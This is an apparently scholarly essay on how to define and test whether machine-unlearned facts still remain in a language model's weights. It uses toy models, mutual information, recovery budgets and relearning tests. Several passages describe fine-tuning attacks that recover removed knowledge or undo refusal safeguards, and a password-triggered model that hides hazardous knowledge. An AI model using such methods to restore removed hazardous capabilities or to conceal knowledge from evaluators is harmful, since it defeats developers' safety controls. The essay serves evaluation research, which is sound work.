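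I(Y; f(S(w))) ≤ E[ KL( P(S(w) | D) ‖ P(S₀(w) | Dᵣ) ) ]

where E is the average over possible forget sets. If the right-hand side is zero, no readout can reveal anything about the forgotten data. The right-hand side also counts differences from the reference model that would be the same whatever the forget set contained, so it can be large even when the mutual information is zero.

In simple cases, scrubbing can reach the reference weights exactly. Suppose a model has one weight, which training sets to minimise the total squared distance to the numbers 2, 4 and 9. The result is their mean, 5, but without the 9 it would have been 3. At 5, the loss on the retained numbers, (*w* − 2)² + (*w* − 4)², has a slope of 8 and a curvature of 4. A Newton step subtracts the slope divided by the curvature, which is 2, and so moves the weight from 5 to 3. The loss of a deep network is less regular, so the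 step only comes close to the reference weights, and Golatkar and colleagues add noise to cover the remaining difference.

This calculation needs the retained data. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) examines what a model must store if the unlearning procedure has only the trained model and the deletion request. Suppose that training stores only the largest number in a dataset. The datasets {3, 9} and {4, 9} both produce a 9. If somebody asks for the 9 to be deleted, the correct result is 3 for the first dataset and 4 for the second, but the procedure cannot tell which is correct from the stored 9 alone. The model would have to store the second-largest number as well. In general, the trained model must hold at least enough information about its dataset to distinguish between the retrained models that possible deletion requests would require. Supporting this kind of unlearning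 may therefore require a model to store more information about its training data than it otherwise would.

### How much noise is enough

To calculate the noise bound for one weight, suppose that training sets the weight to 0.8 if the WHO dates from 1948 and 0.2 if it dates from 1949, and that a reference model trained without either date has 0.5. The developer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the weight in both models. The KL divergence is then the squared difference from the reference divided by 2σ², or 0.3² / (2σ²). An attacker who reads the noisy weight will guess 1948 if it is above 0.5 and 1949 if it is below.

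| Noise σ | KL bound (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Attacker guesses right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.5 | nearly 1 | 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 84% |
| 1 | 0.065 | 0.062 | 62% |
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 54% |

At σ = 0.1 the bound is 6.5 bits, which is useless because a choice between two years contains only 1 bit. At σ = 3 the attacker does little better than chance, but the noise is ten times larger than the difference it hides and will ruin anything else the weight does. Moving the weight towards the reference value before adding noise works better. If the developer can bring it within 0.05 of that value, noise of σ = 0.1 gives a bound of 0.18 bits.

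When the noise on each weight is independent, the contributions of the weights add up. If a million weights each differ from the reference by only 0.01, with noise of 0.1, each contributes 0.005 nats and together they contribute 5,000. This helps explain the size of the upper bounds that Golatkar and colleagues calculated for real image classifiers, which ranged from about 3,000 nats after scrubbing 100 photographs of one celebrity to 458,000 nats after scrubbing an entire class of CIFAR-10. The true amounts may be far smaller. The bounds also cover only data used in fine-tuning, not data used in pre-training, the earlier and longer stage at which language models learn most of their facts.

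### From activations to weights

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020), in *Forgetting Outside the Box*, extended the framework to what they call the final activations, meaning the scores or probabilities that a network outputs. The forget set D_f influences the weights, and the weights determine the activations on a given set of inputs. By the data-processing inequality, a step in such a chain can lose information but never add any. For any piece of information *y* about the forget set,

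I(y; activations) ≤ I(D_f; activations) ≤ I(D_f; weights)

The same reasoning works at every layer, because a model computes all its activations from its weights and its input. But an arbitrary fact could also reach the activations through the input. With *X* for the input and *A* for the activations,

I(Y; A) ≤ I(Y; W, X) = I(Y; W) + I(Y; X|W)

The last term measures the information the input adds about the fact beyond what the weights provide. If it is zero, then I(Y; A) ≤ I(Y; W), so the weights must also depend statistically on any fact that is present in the activations. The term is zero even for a prompt that an attacker designed by studying the weights, as long as the attacker used no other knowledge of the fact.

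This condition fails if the question contains the answer, and it is not always obvious when it does. The probes in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* predict whether an input belongs to the forget set. On a benchmark of invented authors, a Llama model's activations before and after unlearning shared 0.41 bits of information about membership in the forget set when the method was training in reverse, and 0.08 bits when it was RMU. But the text of a question already determines whether it is in the forget set, so the activations of any model that can tell the questions apart could carry this information. We therefore can't use the inequality to conclude anything about the weights. The better evidence is that the figure was only 0.002 bits for a model retrained without the forget set.

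A probe can also give answers it learned in its own training. Reisizadeh and colleagues scored their decoders on a held-out part of the forget set, but that part must also be independent of the rest. If a training question is about the same event as a test question, the decoder may learn the test answer from it.

Guessable facts cause a different problem. If first names hint at birth years, even a reference model's weights will depend on the years, because the model can learn about names from the retain set. Deeb and Roger therefore apply their criterion only to facts that are practically impossible to guess. For example, general knowledge can't settle whether the WHO was founded in 1948 or 1949, though it does rule out a date a million years ago. Golatkar and colleagues treat the retained data as fixed and known, so they count only what the weights add to it.

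Some papers instead measure mutual information across questions, with the weights held fixed. Reisizadeh and colleagues do this and prove that a model's last hidden layer can carry any amount of information about the answers while its output reveals none. This happens if the information lies along a direction that adds the same amount to every possible word's score, because equal additions leave the probabilities unchanged. But an activation can carry information across questions without depending on the fact being asked about. In a toy model with a blank table, an activation that records only the name has 2 bits of information about the birth year across the 100 questions, because each name belongs to a person with one particular year. Yet nobody could work out the year from that activation without a separate list of birth years. Scoring a decoder on held-out answers guards against mistaking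 this kind of information for dependence on the fact.

The converse is false, because the weights can carry information that the activations lack. In the toy model with the gate before the table, let *Y* be all 100 birth years, so H(Y) is 200 bits. The table leaves no uncertainty about them, so I(Y; W) = 200 − 0 = 200 bits. The activations are all zero and leave all 200 bits of uncertainty, so I(Y; A) = 200 − 200 = 0, and the gap between the two sides of the inequality is as large as possible.

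In their experiments on image classifiers, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto also found bounds for the outputs that were orders of magnitude lower than those for the weights at the same accuracy. The bound for outputs grows with the number of queries, while the bound for weights grows with the number of weights. Querying the network with the forgotten images revealed more than querying it with other images. They left open whether someone with unlimited queries could learn as much as someone with the weights. In the toy model, unlimited queries would reveal less than the weights, because every input gives zero.

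### One trained model

Mutual information applies to quantities that vary, but a developer has only one set of weights, and the WHO has only one founding year. So it is unclear what it means for these particular weights to contain information.

Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, answer with a definition that works for a single network. They choose a distribution *P* over possible weights before seeing the data and another, *Q*, afterwards. *Q* can be wide for a weight whose exact value hardly matters, but must be narrow for one that the task needs precisely. The best *Q* minimises

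expected loss + β KL(Q ‖ P)

and the KL term at this minimum is the information in the weights. It is roughly the cost of describing the weights precisely enough for the task, where β determines how precise that is. *P* and *Q* are free choices, which Achille and colleagues compare to choosing a unit of measurement. If the dataset does vary, there is a choice that recovers the standard measure. When *Q* is the distribution of weights that training produces from each dataset, and *P* is the average of these distributions, the expected KL term equals the mutual information between the weights and the data.

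These choices determine whether a measure counts hidden knowledge. In the toy model with *g* = 0, let *P* be uniform over all 4¹⁰⁰ possible tables. If *Q* puts all its probability on the table that training produced, the KL divergence is log₂ 4¹⁰⁰ = 200 bits. But changing the table does not affect the loss while *g* is 0, so the best *Q* is *P* itself, and the information is zero. A measure that counts only the precision the model currently needs therefore misses everything behind the gate.

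Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, raise the same objection to mutual information and use Kolmogorov complexity instead, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. They measure the information a model holds about a text by how many bits shorter the shortest program for that text becomes when it can use the model. This measure needs no distribution over models. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so they estimate the difference in length from the probabilities the model assigns to the text. When they trained small language models on random strings, which contain nothing to learn except the strings themselves, the models stored about 3.6 bits per weight.

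By the definition, the toy model holds almost all 200 bits, because someone with the weights can reproduce the birth years with a very short program that reads the table. But the estimate is zero, because it depends on the model's outputs, and with the gate closed the model gives every year the same probability.

Invented facts are a more practical solution. If a developer draws birth years at random for many people, one model contains many independent draws, and an average over people can replace an average over possible worlds. Deeb and Roger take this approach, using accuracy on held-out facts as an approximate measure of mutual information.

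Achille and colleagues also connect information in the weights to information in the activations, but their result concerns the model's input. They define the effective information in the activations as the information about a new input that remains there after adding a tolerable amount of noise to the weights. They show that this quantity falls as one measure of information in the weights falls, which helps explain why networks learn to ignore irrelevant details of an image. The result does not establish whether a forgotten training fact appears in the activations.

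### Differences that never affect behaviour

Many settings of a large network's weights can produce the same outputs. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. The pairs (2, 3) and (3, 2) both multiply the input by 6, so the network gives the same answer to every question with either pair. If training on 1948 led to the first pair and training on 1949 to the second, the weights would contain 1 bit about the founding year, and the fact would be present by Deeb and Roger's criterion.

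Golatkar, Achille and Soatto use the term "null space" for the directions in which the weights can move without changing the outputs. They argue that a bound on the weights may be too strict if attackers can only send queries, since it counts differences that those attackers cannot detect. They still do not accept hiding an output as real forgetting.

The objection is much weaker once the weights are public, because a change to the weights that doesn't affect the outputs now can affect them after someone changes another weight. In the toy model, all 400 entries of the table lie in the null space until someone sets *g* back to 1, so an evaluator who ignored the null space would ignore the table.

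Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the criterion can still be stricter than safety requires, since it may be enough to make the information sufficiently hard to access. Zero mutual information rules out recovery from the weights, but a positive value does not show that anyone could exploit the dependence.

### What researchers can measure

Calculating I(U(θ); Y) directly would mean training and unlearning many models in each possible world, which would take too much computation for a large language model. Bounds that can be calculated may be extremely loose. Achille and colleagues compared the mutual information with such bounds in a one-weight model that estimates the average of 100 numbers. The mutual information was about 4 nats, whereas the best bound based on Gaussian distributions was between 4,000 and 5,000 nats.

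Mutual information is easier to handle in a model's outputs than in its weights. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) uses it in an unlearning method to limit how accurately anyone could detect the extra effect of the forgotten data on the model's output probabilities. The limit does not extend to the weights. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* estimates information in the activations from the success of trained decoders. This gives a lower bound, which can show that unlearning failed but not that it succeeded. The paper leaves the weights to future work.

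Successful recovery also gives a lower bound for the weights. Suppose someone recovers facts with four equally likely answers and has an error rate of *e*. Fano's inequality guarantees that the mutual information per fact is at least

2 − h(e) − e log₂ 3

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). If the recovery is 90% accurate and used no other source of information about the answers, the weights contain at least 1.37 of the 2 bits for each fact. At 25% accuracy, which is chance, the lower bound is zero. That is compatible with independence, but also with an attacker who used a poor method.

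Developers can guarantee zero dependence by design. In *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2020) divide an image classifier's weights into two sets. They train the core weights only on data that nobody will ask them to remove, and the user weights on the rest, the user data. Setting the user weights to zero removes all the information about the user data, because the core weights never depended on it. The developer has to separate the data before training, and a fact that also appears in the core data will remain in the core weights.

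### The cost of recovery

Mutual information assumes an attacker with unlimited resources. Golatkar and colleagues acknowledge this drawback in their framework, where the worst-case attacker knows the full training procedure and could simulate every possible training run.

Suppose that training and unlearning are deterministic, and that an attacker knows everything about them except whether the data gives the WHO's founding year as 1948 or 1949. The attacker can run the whole process once with each year and see which run reproduces the published weights. If the two results differ at all, even in the last decimal place of one weight, the mutual information between the year and the weights is the full 1 bit. Recovering the year this way takes two complete training runs, so looking it up would probably be easier.

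Recovering all 100 birth years by the same method could require up to 4¹⁰⁰ training runs, or more than 10⁶⁰. In the toy model with the closed gate, recovering them takes one change to one weight. The mutual information is 200 bits in both cases, so a definition that distinguishes them has to specify how much computation the attacker may use.

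## Presence as cheap recovery: adding a budget

A set of facts has weight-level presence in a model if an attacker with access to the weights can recover the facts within a stated resource budget, and the same budget would not be enough without those weights. The toy model with its gate before the table easily meets this definition, since changing one weight brings back all 100 birth years.

### The terms of the claim

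Anyone who makes such a claim has to settle six things in advance.

| Term | Example for the toy model |
|---|---|
| Allowed procedures | Any program that reads or changes the weights |
| Computation | One second on a laptop |
| Data | No training examples |
| Outside knowledge | The design of the model, but no birth years |
| Success rate | At least 90 of the 100 years correct |
| Cost without the weights | Collecting the years from other records, at 2 bits each |

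Let *c*(*W*) be the lowest cost at which an allowed procedure reaches the required success rate with weights *W*. Let *W*₀ be the weights of a reference model, which never saw the facts, and *B* the budget. The facts are present if

*c*(*W*) ≤ *B* < *c*(*W*₀)

A single budget for computation and data is a simplification, because the two do not trade off at a fixed rate. Evaluators may prefer a separate limit for each.

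Changing any of the terms can reverse the verdict. Suppose the developer has shifted the table's columns by a random number of places, from zero to three. An attacker who knows no birth years must guess the shift and will be right a quarter of the time, but one who knows a single person's year can work out the shift and read the other 99.

Existing tests of unlearning also assume different attackers, and Deeb and Roger sort them by attacker. Direct prompting tests whether ordinary users could come across the information by accident, while measuring how quickly a model relearns the information tests whether attackers with little computing power could recover it. In their own test, the attacker has the weights and some of the forgotten facts, and tries to recover others.

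### The cost of learning the fact afresh

Without the comparison in the last row, every public fact would count as present in every model. Anyone who knows that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 can fine-tune a model on that fact, and the model will then give the right year, but the year came from the fine-tuning data. The test therefore has to measure how much work the original weights save. Casper and colleagues note that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous.

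Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, build this comparison into a definition. They let C(T_δ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a score of δ on a task T, and C(T_δ | θ) the length of the shortest program that does so with access to the weights θ. The information that the model contains about the task is the difference:

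I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

Suppose the task in the toy model is to name birth years with 90% accuracy. Of the 2²⁰⁰ possible lists of years, about 2⁶⁰ differ from the true list in at most ten places. A program without the weights has to specify one of these, which takes about 200 − 60 = 140 bits, while a program with the weights only has to set *g* to 1. Ignoring the fixed length of the code, the model therefore contains almost all of the 140 bits.

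Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three open models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Before any adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. They also tried starting the 7-billion-weight version from random weights, which is close to learning from scratch. It reached at most 1.1%, compared with 67.6% from the pre-trained weights, so the adaptation data alone cannot explain the success.

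As with Kolmogorov complexity, researchers can only estimate these lengths, and the measured values are upper bounds. The first term, C(T_δ), is even harder to estimate, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues could not do so. They still propose using the measure to decide whether to release weights. If I(T_δ; θ) is low for a dangerous task, publishing the weights does not make the task easier.

The comparison also helps with an objection from a comment on Fabien Roger's post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*. Suppose a "magical scalpel" could cut everything about Harry Potter out of a model. The cut might leave a hole of a particular shape, and a little fine-tuning on Harry Potter could restore what was removed. A test based on fine-tuning would then seem too strict. Someone replied that an attacker could also exploit the hole. Comparing the cut model with a reference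 model can settle such a case. If both learn the material equally quickly from the same data, the material was easy to learn. If the cut model learns faster, its weights still contain something about Harry Potter.

### Encrypting the table

Suppose the developer of the toy model encrypts the 200 bits in the table with a random 128-bit key, replaces the birth years with the encrypted bits, and deletes the key. The attacker knows the cipher but not the key.

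Each possible key turns the encrypted table back into one list of birth years, so at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁰⁰ lists remain possible. Someone with the weights and unlimited computing power is therefore left with at most 128 bits of uncertainty, and

I(W; Y) = 200 − H(Y|W) ≥ 200 − 128 = 72 bits

The criterion of statistical dependence implies that the developer has not removed the birth years. But there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys, and trying them all at a trillion per second would take about 10¹⁹ years. Even then, the attacker would have an enormous number of candidate lists and no way to tell which was right.

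Outside knowledge would help the attacker choose the right key, because each birth year they already know rules out about three quarters of the wrong keys. With 70 known years, the chance that any wrong key survives is about 1 in 4,000, and the right key then gives the other 30 years. But the attacker still has to try the keys, so this recovery is as infeasible as before.

A shorter key would change the verdict. *Small Leaks Sink Great Ships* (2026), which analyses security protocols that use short keys, lets an attacker recover a key of *k* bits by trying up to 2^*k* values, but only if *k* is within a budget fixed in advance. One of its attackers has a budget of 32 bits. At a trillion keys a second, trying every 32-bit key takes less than a hundredth of a second. If the developer had used a 32-bit key, an attacker who knew 20 of the birth years could almost certainly recover the other 80.

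Now suppose that the key is as long as the data, with 200 random bits, and that the developer uses it once and deletes it. The table codes 1950 as 00, 1960 as 01, 1970 as 10 and 1980 as 11, and the cipher flips each bit of the year wherever the key has a 1. A person born in 1970 whose part of the key is 01 gets the entry 11. Someone who reads 11 learns nothing about the year, because each of the four years could have produced it with one of four equally likely keys. Like a table overwritten at random, the encrypted table has zero mutual information with the years. All 200 bits of uncertainty remain, and knowing 99 of the years would not help someone work out the last.

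Two things can be almost completely dependent statistically even when recovering one from the other would take an infeasible amount of computation. With a million people, the table would hold 2 million bits, and encrypting it with a 128-bit key would leave at least 1,999,872 bits of dependence between the table and its encrypted version. Without the key, nobody could recover any of those bits, provided that the cipher has no weakness that allows a shortcut. Cryptographers have good reasons to believe that standard ciphers have no such weakness, but they have not proved it.

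Another comment on Roger's post describes a similar possibility in a language model, which would "forget" hazardous information on most prompts but recall it if the prompt contained a password. If nobody could extract the information without the password, even with full access to the weights, the information would appear to be gone in a fine-tuning test. The developer who kept the password could still retrieve it with one prompt.

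### Information for an observer with limited time

Shannon's measures ignore the time it takes to use information. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define information for an observer who has only a limited time *T*. They consider every program *P* that can assign probabilities to the data *X*, and draw samples from them, within that time. The best program is the one with the smallest sum of its own length |*P*| and its average surprise at the data:

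P* = argmin { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }

The length |P*| is the epiplexity, S_T(X), which measures how much structure the observer can learn from the data. The remaining surprise, E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), which measures what the observer cannot predict. Finzi and colleagues estimated both for patterns that grow from simple rules on a row of cells. One rule gave repetitive patterns with little of either quantity. Another gave patterns that looked like noise, with high entropy and almost no epiplexity. A third gave patterns with some entropy and high epiplexity.

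One of their theorems applies to encryption. A pseudorandom generator stretches *k* random bits into *n* bits that no efficient program can tell from truly random ones. The Shannon entropy of the output is still only *k*. For an observer limited to polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size), the entropy satisfies

n − 2 − nε < H(output) ≤ n + c

where ε is negligible for long keys and *c* is a constant. The epiplexity is at most *c* + *n*ε, so the output looks like pure noise with nothing to learn. One common kind of cipher hides data by combining them with such output, which is how 128 bits of key can conceal 200 bits of birth years from anyone with limited time. The theorem assumes that pseudorandom generators exist and describes what happens as keys get longer, so it gives no exact figure for a 128-bit key.

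Usable information restricts the observer's predictors, while Finzi and colleagues limit the program's running time and also penalize its length. Computation can increase either kind of information, so the inequality that bounded the information in activations by the information in weights does not carry over to limited observers unless the budget includes the computation that produces the activations.

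### Charging for a probe

A probe reads activations, but the attacker has to compute them from the weights. Running the model, fitting the probe and applying it to new questions are therefore steps of one procedure with access to the weights. If the whole procedure recovers the facts within the budget but fails on a reference model, the facts are present in the weights as well as in the activations.

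The budget has to include the probe's training data. In the toy model with the gate after the table, an attacker could fit a probe on the birth years of 20 people, which contain 40 bits. If these people cover all four years, the probe can learn which position in the activations stands for which year and then read the other 80 people's years, which contain 160 bits. An attacker who fits the probe on all 100 people also gets every answer right, but learns nothing new because they already supplied all 200 bits. The logit lens needs no labelled answers, so its budget is mainly the compute needed to run the model.

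In the activation patching test by Lee and colleagues, the decoder is the full model, which had learned the forgotten facts. An attacker who already had the full model could ask it for them directly. If the full model counts as outside knowledge, recovery takes no more effort with a reference model's weights than with the unlearned model's, so *c*(*W*₀) also falls within the budget. A high degree of residual knowledge on this test is good evidence about the activations, but to show presence in the weights, the evaluator would have to decode the same activations without a model that knows the answers.

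### One success and many failures

The definition refers to any allowed procedure, which makes presence much easier to prove than absence. One successful recovery is enough to prove presence, whereas a failed attempt rules out only the procedure that someone tried. Deeb and Roger write the developer's aim as choosing the unlearning method *U* that solves

min_U max_Attack E[ accuracy on *V* after the attack ]

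where *V* is the set of forgotten facts that the attacker has not seen. Any one attack gives a lower bound on the maximum. They conclude that accuracy near chance on *V* means only that the mutual information is "probably low".

A long attack can still fail if it leaves a necessary parameter fixed. Suppose a tester fine-tunes the toy model with the gate before the table, but adjusts only the table's 400 entries and leaves *g* at 0. The entries do not affect the output while *g* is 0, so even 10,000 steps of training would recover nothing. A tester who also adjusted *g* could succeed at once.

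The record of published defences is another reason for caution. *TamperBench* (2026), a collection of standard attacks and measurements, cites an observation that researchers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of adversarial fine-tuning. When other teams tested the best defences, they resisted only several hundred steps. According to the discussion under Roger's post, one defence failed when testers chose a better learning rate, and another failed when they used a common lightweight form of fine-tuning.

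### Evidence for absence

The strongest evidence comes from how the developer made the model. If training never included a fact, or anything from which the model could infer it, the weights cannot depend on it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) came close to this by filtering text on potentially dangerous biology out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The paper reports that the models withstood a budget of up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on related text. Filters can miss documents, so these models are only approximately reference models for these facts. The models could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt, but that is outside knowledge, not recovery from the weights.

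If a model did learn the facts, a developer could show that, after unlearning, nobody can tell it from a reference model. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) defines this test as a game. An adversary chooses the training data and the forget set and receives the original model. The adversary then sees two more models in random order, one unlearned and one retrained without the forget set, and must identify which is which. The unlearning method passes if no efficient adversary can do noticeably better than chance. Passing would rule out cheap recovery, because an efficient procedure that recovered facts only from the unlearned model would also identify it.

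Brimhall and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on small image classifiers, and none passed. The adversary was right more than 60% of the time for every size of forget set, and always right when the forget set was an entire class. The paper also proves that an unlearning method without randomness cannot pass if training is random, because the adversary can run the method on the original model and see which of the two models matches the result. But failing does not show that facts remain, since the adversary could also identify the model from a harmless mark left by unlearning.

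A mathematical guarantee can cover even attackers with unlimited time. Under (ε, δ)-unlearning, which *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) adapts from the privacy literature, the unlearned weights must have nearly the same distribution as weights that never depended on the forget set. If a procedure recovers a fact from such reference weights with probability *p*, it recovers the fact from the unlearned weights with probability at most

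e^ε *p* + δ

With four equally likely birth years, *p* is 25%. If δ is close to zero, the limit is about 28% for ε = 0.1 and 68% for ε = 1. Above ε = 1.4, the limit exceeds 100% and is useless. Retraining from scratch achieves ε = δ = 0.

Such a proof holds only if its assumptions do, including that the developer followed the procedure. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that an outsider cannot verify this from the weights alone. A model's owner may be able to replace the training steps that used a deleted example with plausible steps that did not, and still arrive at the same weights. Like other comparisons with a reference model, the guarantee also covers only what the forget set added. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) therefore proposes calling the removal of that contribution "untraining".

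Evaluators have to search for the knowledge when they have neither a clean training record nor a proof. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports experiments with many kinds of attack, including 11 on nine models trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning tended to succeed more often than attacks that change only the prompt, so its success rate can serve as a cautious estimate of how often prompts might succeed. Three underlying factors accounted for 96% of the variation in success across the nine models. This suggests that a varied set of attacks can indicate how well similar ones would work, though nine models are a small sample and a new kind of attack may not follow the pattern.

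### Drawing out knowledge or teaching it

When fine-tuning makes a model answer correctly, it may have drawn out knowledge that was already there, which researchers call elicitation, or taught the model something new. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, distinguish the two by how much information the model has to absorb. As in Voita and Titov's test for probes, Alice sends Bob the answers to a series of questions, but here the language model itself does the predicting and trains on each answer after it arrives. The excess description length is

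EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − *n* L_test

where ℓᵢ is the model's surprise at answer *i* just before training on it, *n* is the number of answers, and L_test is the finished model's average surprise at new answers from the same source. The sum is the length of Alice's message. The difference is the part that the model has turned into better predictions. If the labels are random, the average is zero however long the training lasts.

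Suppose Alice and Bob start with the toy model whose gate comes before an intact table, with *g* = 0. It gives each year a probability of 25%, so its loss on the first answer is 2 bits. The table has no effect while *g* is 0, so training can reduce the error only by changing *g*. If the first update opens the gate fully, the loss on every later answer is zero and the EDL is 2 bits. With a blank table, the model has to learn each person separately. If Alice draws people at random until all 100 have come up, each person's first appearance adds 2 bits, repeats add nothing, and the EDL is 200 bits.

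This measure differs from the others on the encrypted tables. The figures below leave out the fixed length of any code, though that length would be negligible only for a much larger table.

| State of the table | Mutual information | Shortest addition that restores the years | EDL of relearning | Feasible recovery from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact behind a closed gate | 200 bits | A new value for *g* | 2 bits | Yes |
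| Encrypted, 128-bit key deleted | At least 72 bits | The key, 128 bits | 200 bits | No |
| Encrypted, 200-bit key deleted | 0 | 200 bits | 200 bits | No |

Under Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definition, the second table contains about 72 bits of information about the birth years, because a program that includes the 128-bit key would be shorter than one that lists all the years. This definition doesn't count the computation needed to find the program, whereas EDL depends on what a training algorithm finds. No feasible algorithm will find the key, so relearning from the second table can do no better than starting from a blank one.

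In real models, elicitation also takes far less information. *Bits That Count* applies EDL to several families of models and reports a difference of orders of magnitude, including cases where a single example was enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts trained weights instead of bits. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

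Donoway and colleagues report a similar contrast for fine-tuning that trains only a small set of weights. This method began to fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained weight for elicitation, but only above 1 bit for teaching. In a more direct test, they taught a model multiplication in one notation before training it on a related task. Training on the related task then behaved like elicitation and needed about 10 to 100 times less information. This is the most convincing of these results because the researchers had put the knowledge in the model themselves.

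An EDL figure still needs a comparison. Donoway and colleagues point out that it depends on the training algorithm, so a defence that only slows fine-tuning could make hidden knowledge look like newly learned knowledge. Part of the figure may also come from learning the answer format, so they recommend scoring only the answers themselves.

Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity with almost the same calculation, the area under the training-loss curve above its final level. They warn that this is a heuristic, and offer a more rigorous method that is typically 2 to 10 times slower. To test for hidden knowledge, an evaluator could run the same training on the unlearned model and a reference model. If both end at the same loss, the difference between the two areas estimates how many bits the unlearned weights saved. For the toy model with the closed gate, the difference is 200 − 2 = 198 bits.

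## Relearning as a test of what the weights hold

A relearning test fine-tunes an unlearned model and measures how fast or fully the forgotten knowledge returns. Fine-tuning can change any weight, so it can bring back knowledge that leaves no trace in the activations. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), fine-tuning restored forgotten knowledge that lightweight changes, such as compressing the unlearned model's weights to 4 bits, did not.

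Researchers use three designs for relearning tests. They can fine-tune on the forgotten data and time how long the model takes to relearn it. They can fine-tune on a few samples, which may only be related to the forgotten material, and check how much of the rest comes back. Or they can train on many of the forgotten facts and score only other, independent ones, which is called a held-out-fact test. In each case, they have to make sure that the knowledge came from the weights and not from the fine-tuning data.

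### Timing the return

Golatkar and colleagues used relearning time as one of several checks on their scrubbing methods. They trained image classifiers on 500 pictures, tried to remove 25 of them, and then fine-tuned on all 500. The relearning time was the number of passes through the data before the loss on the 25 pictures fell to the original network's level. They treated it as a proxy for the information left in the weights and compared it with a reference model's relearning time. Further training on the other 475 pictures, a simple form of unlearning, did badly by this measure.

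We can follow such a test in the toy model with its gate before the table if the model gives probabilities. Let each correct year have an entry of 4 in the table instead of 1, and let softmax turn the four scores into probabilities. With the gate open, the correct year gets e⁴/(e⁴ + 3), or 94.8%. With *g* = 0, every score is 0 and each year gets 25%. An evaluator now fine-tunes all the weights on 80 of the 100 people. For each of them, the loss *L* and its slope with respect to *g* are

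L = −ln p, where p = e^(4g) / (e^(4g) + 3)

dL/dg = −4(1 − p)

At *g* = 0, *p* is 0.25 and the slope is −3. The table entries have no effect while *g* is 0, so a training step of size 0.1 changes only the gate, moving *g* to 0.3. The correct year now scores 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, which gives it a probability of e^1.2 / (e^1.2 + 3) = 0.525, so it is the model's top answer.

The probability passes 80% on the fourth step, while a reference model without the knowledge, which has a blank table and an open gate, needs about 300 steps of the same training. With a step size of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the two counts would be about 40 and 3,000. A relearning time of 40 steps therefore means little without a reference model trained the same way with the same settings. Deeb and Roger argue more generally that without a reliable baseline, no number of steps can settle whether the knowledge was hidden or removed.

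The reference model must also be able to learn normally. A blank table behind a closed gate would never learn, because the slope for *g* is zero while the entries are 0, and the slopes for the entries are zero while *g* is 0. Almost any other model would seem to learn quickly in comparison.

Relearning time becomes harder to interpret if developers train for it, because a long delay could then reflect slower learning instead of missing knowledge. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes both a version of the measure and an unlearning method designed to do well on it. The method combines training in reverse with added noise.

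### A few related samples

A small training set reduces the risk of teaching the knowledge again, but only if it does not contain the answers. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) criticise an earlier test that fine-tuned on the first three Harry Potter books and then asked some questions that those books answer, such as who Harry's friends are. For their own test, they trained a Llama model on Harry Potter material, made it unlearn this, and then fine-tuned it on excerpts that contained neither "Hermione" nor "Granger". Asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily" after unlearning and "Hermione Granger" after the final fine-tuning.

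In this test and a similar one on the books of invented authors, the model produced the missing name or title more than 70% of the time if the unlearning had been light. Recovery was harder after longer unlearning. Fine-tuning for longer did not always help, and in the test on invented authors the success rate fell after about 40 steps.

Relearning can also work with general public text. On a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, Hu and colleagues had another language model grade the answers from 1 to 10. One model scored 5.92 before unlearning, 1.67 after, and 5.2 after fine-tuning on general text that did not directly answer any of the test questions. Part of this rise may reflect restored fluency, since unlearning can leave a model writing garbled text.

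Hu and colleagues ran a simpler experiment that shows what makes such recovery possible. They trained a model on lists of first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared several times, then made it unlearn the lists. Next, they fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". After 17 steps of fine-tuning, they checked how often the model produced the pair.

| Times the pair appeared in the original lists | Pair recovered |
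|---|---|
| 7 | 100% |
| 5 | 97% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 1 | 0% |

Recovery depended on how strongly the original training had tied the two names together, so a result of 0% could mean that unlearning removed the pair, or that the test was too weak to bring back a loose association. Recovery also depended on the fine-tuning text. Lists ending in "Anthony" recovered the pair every time, lists of women's names 20% of the time, and gibberish 9% of the time.

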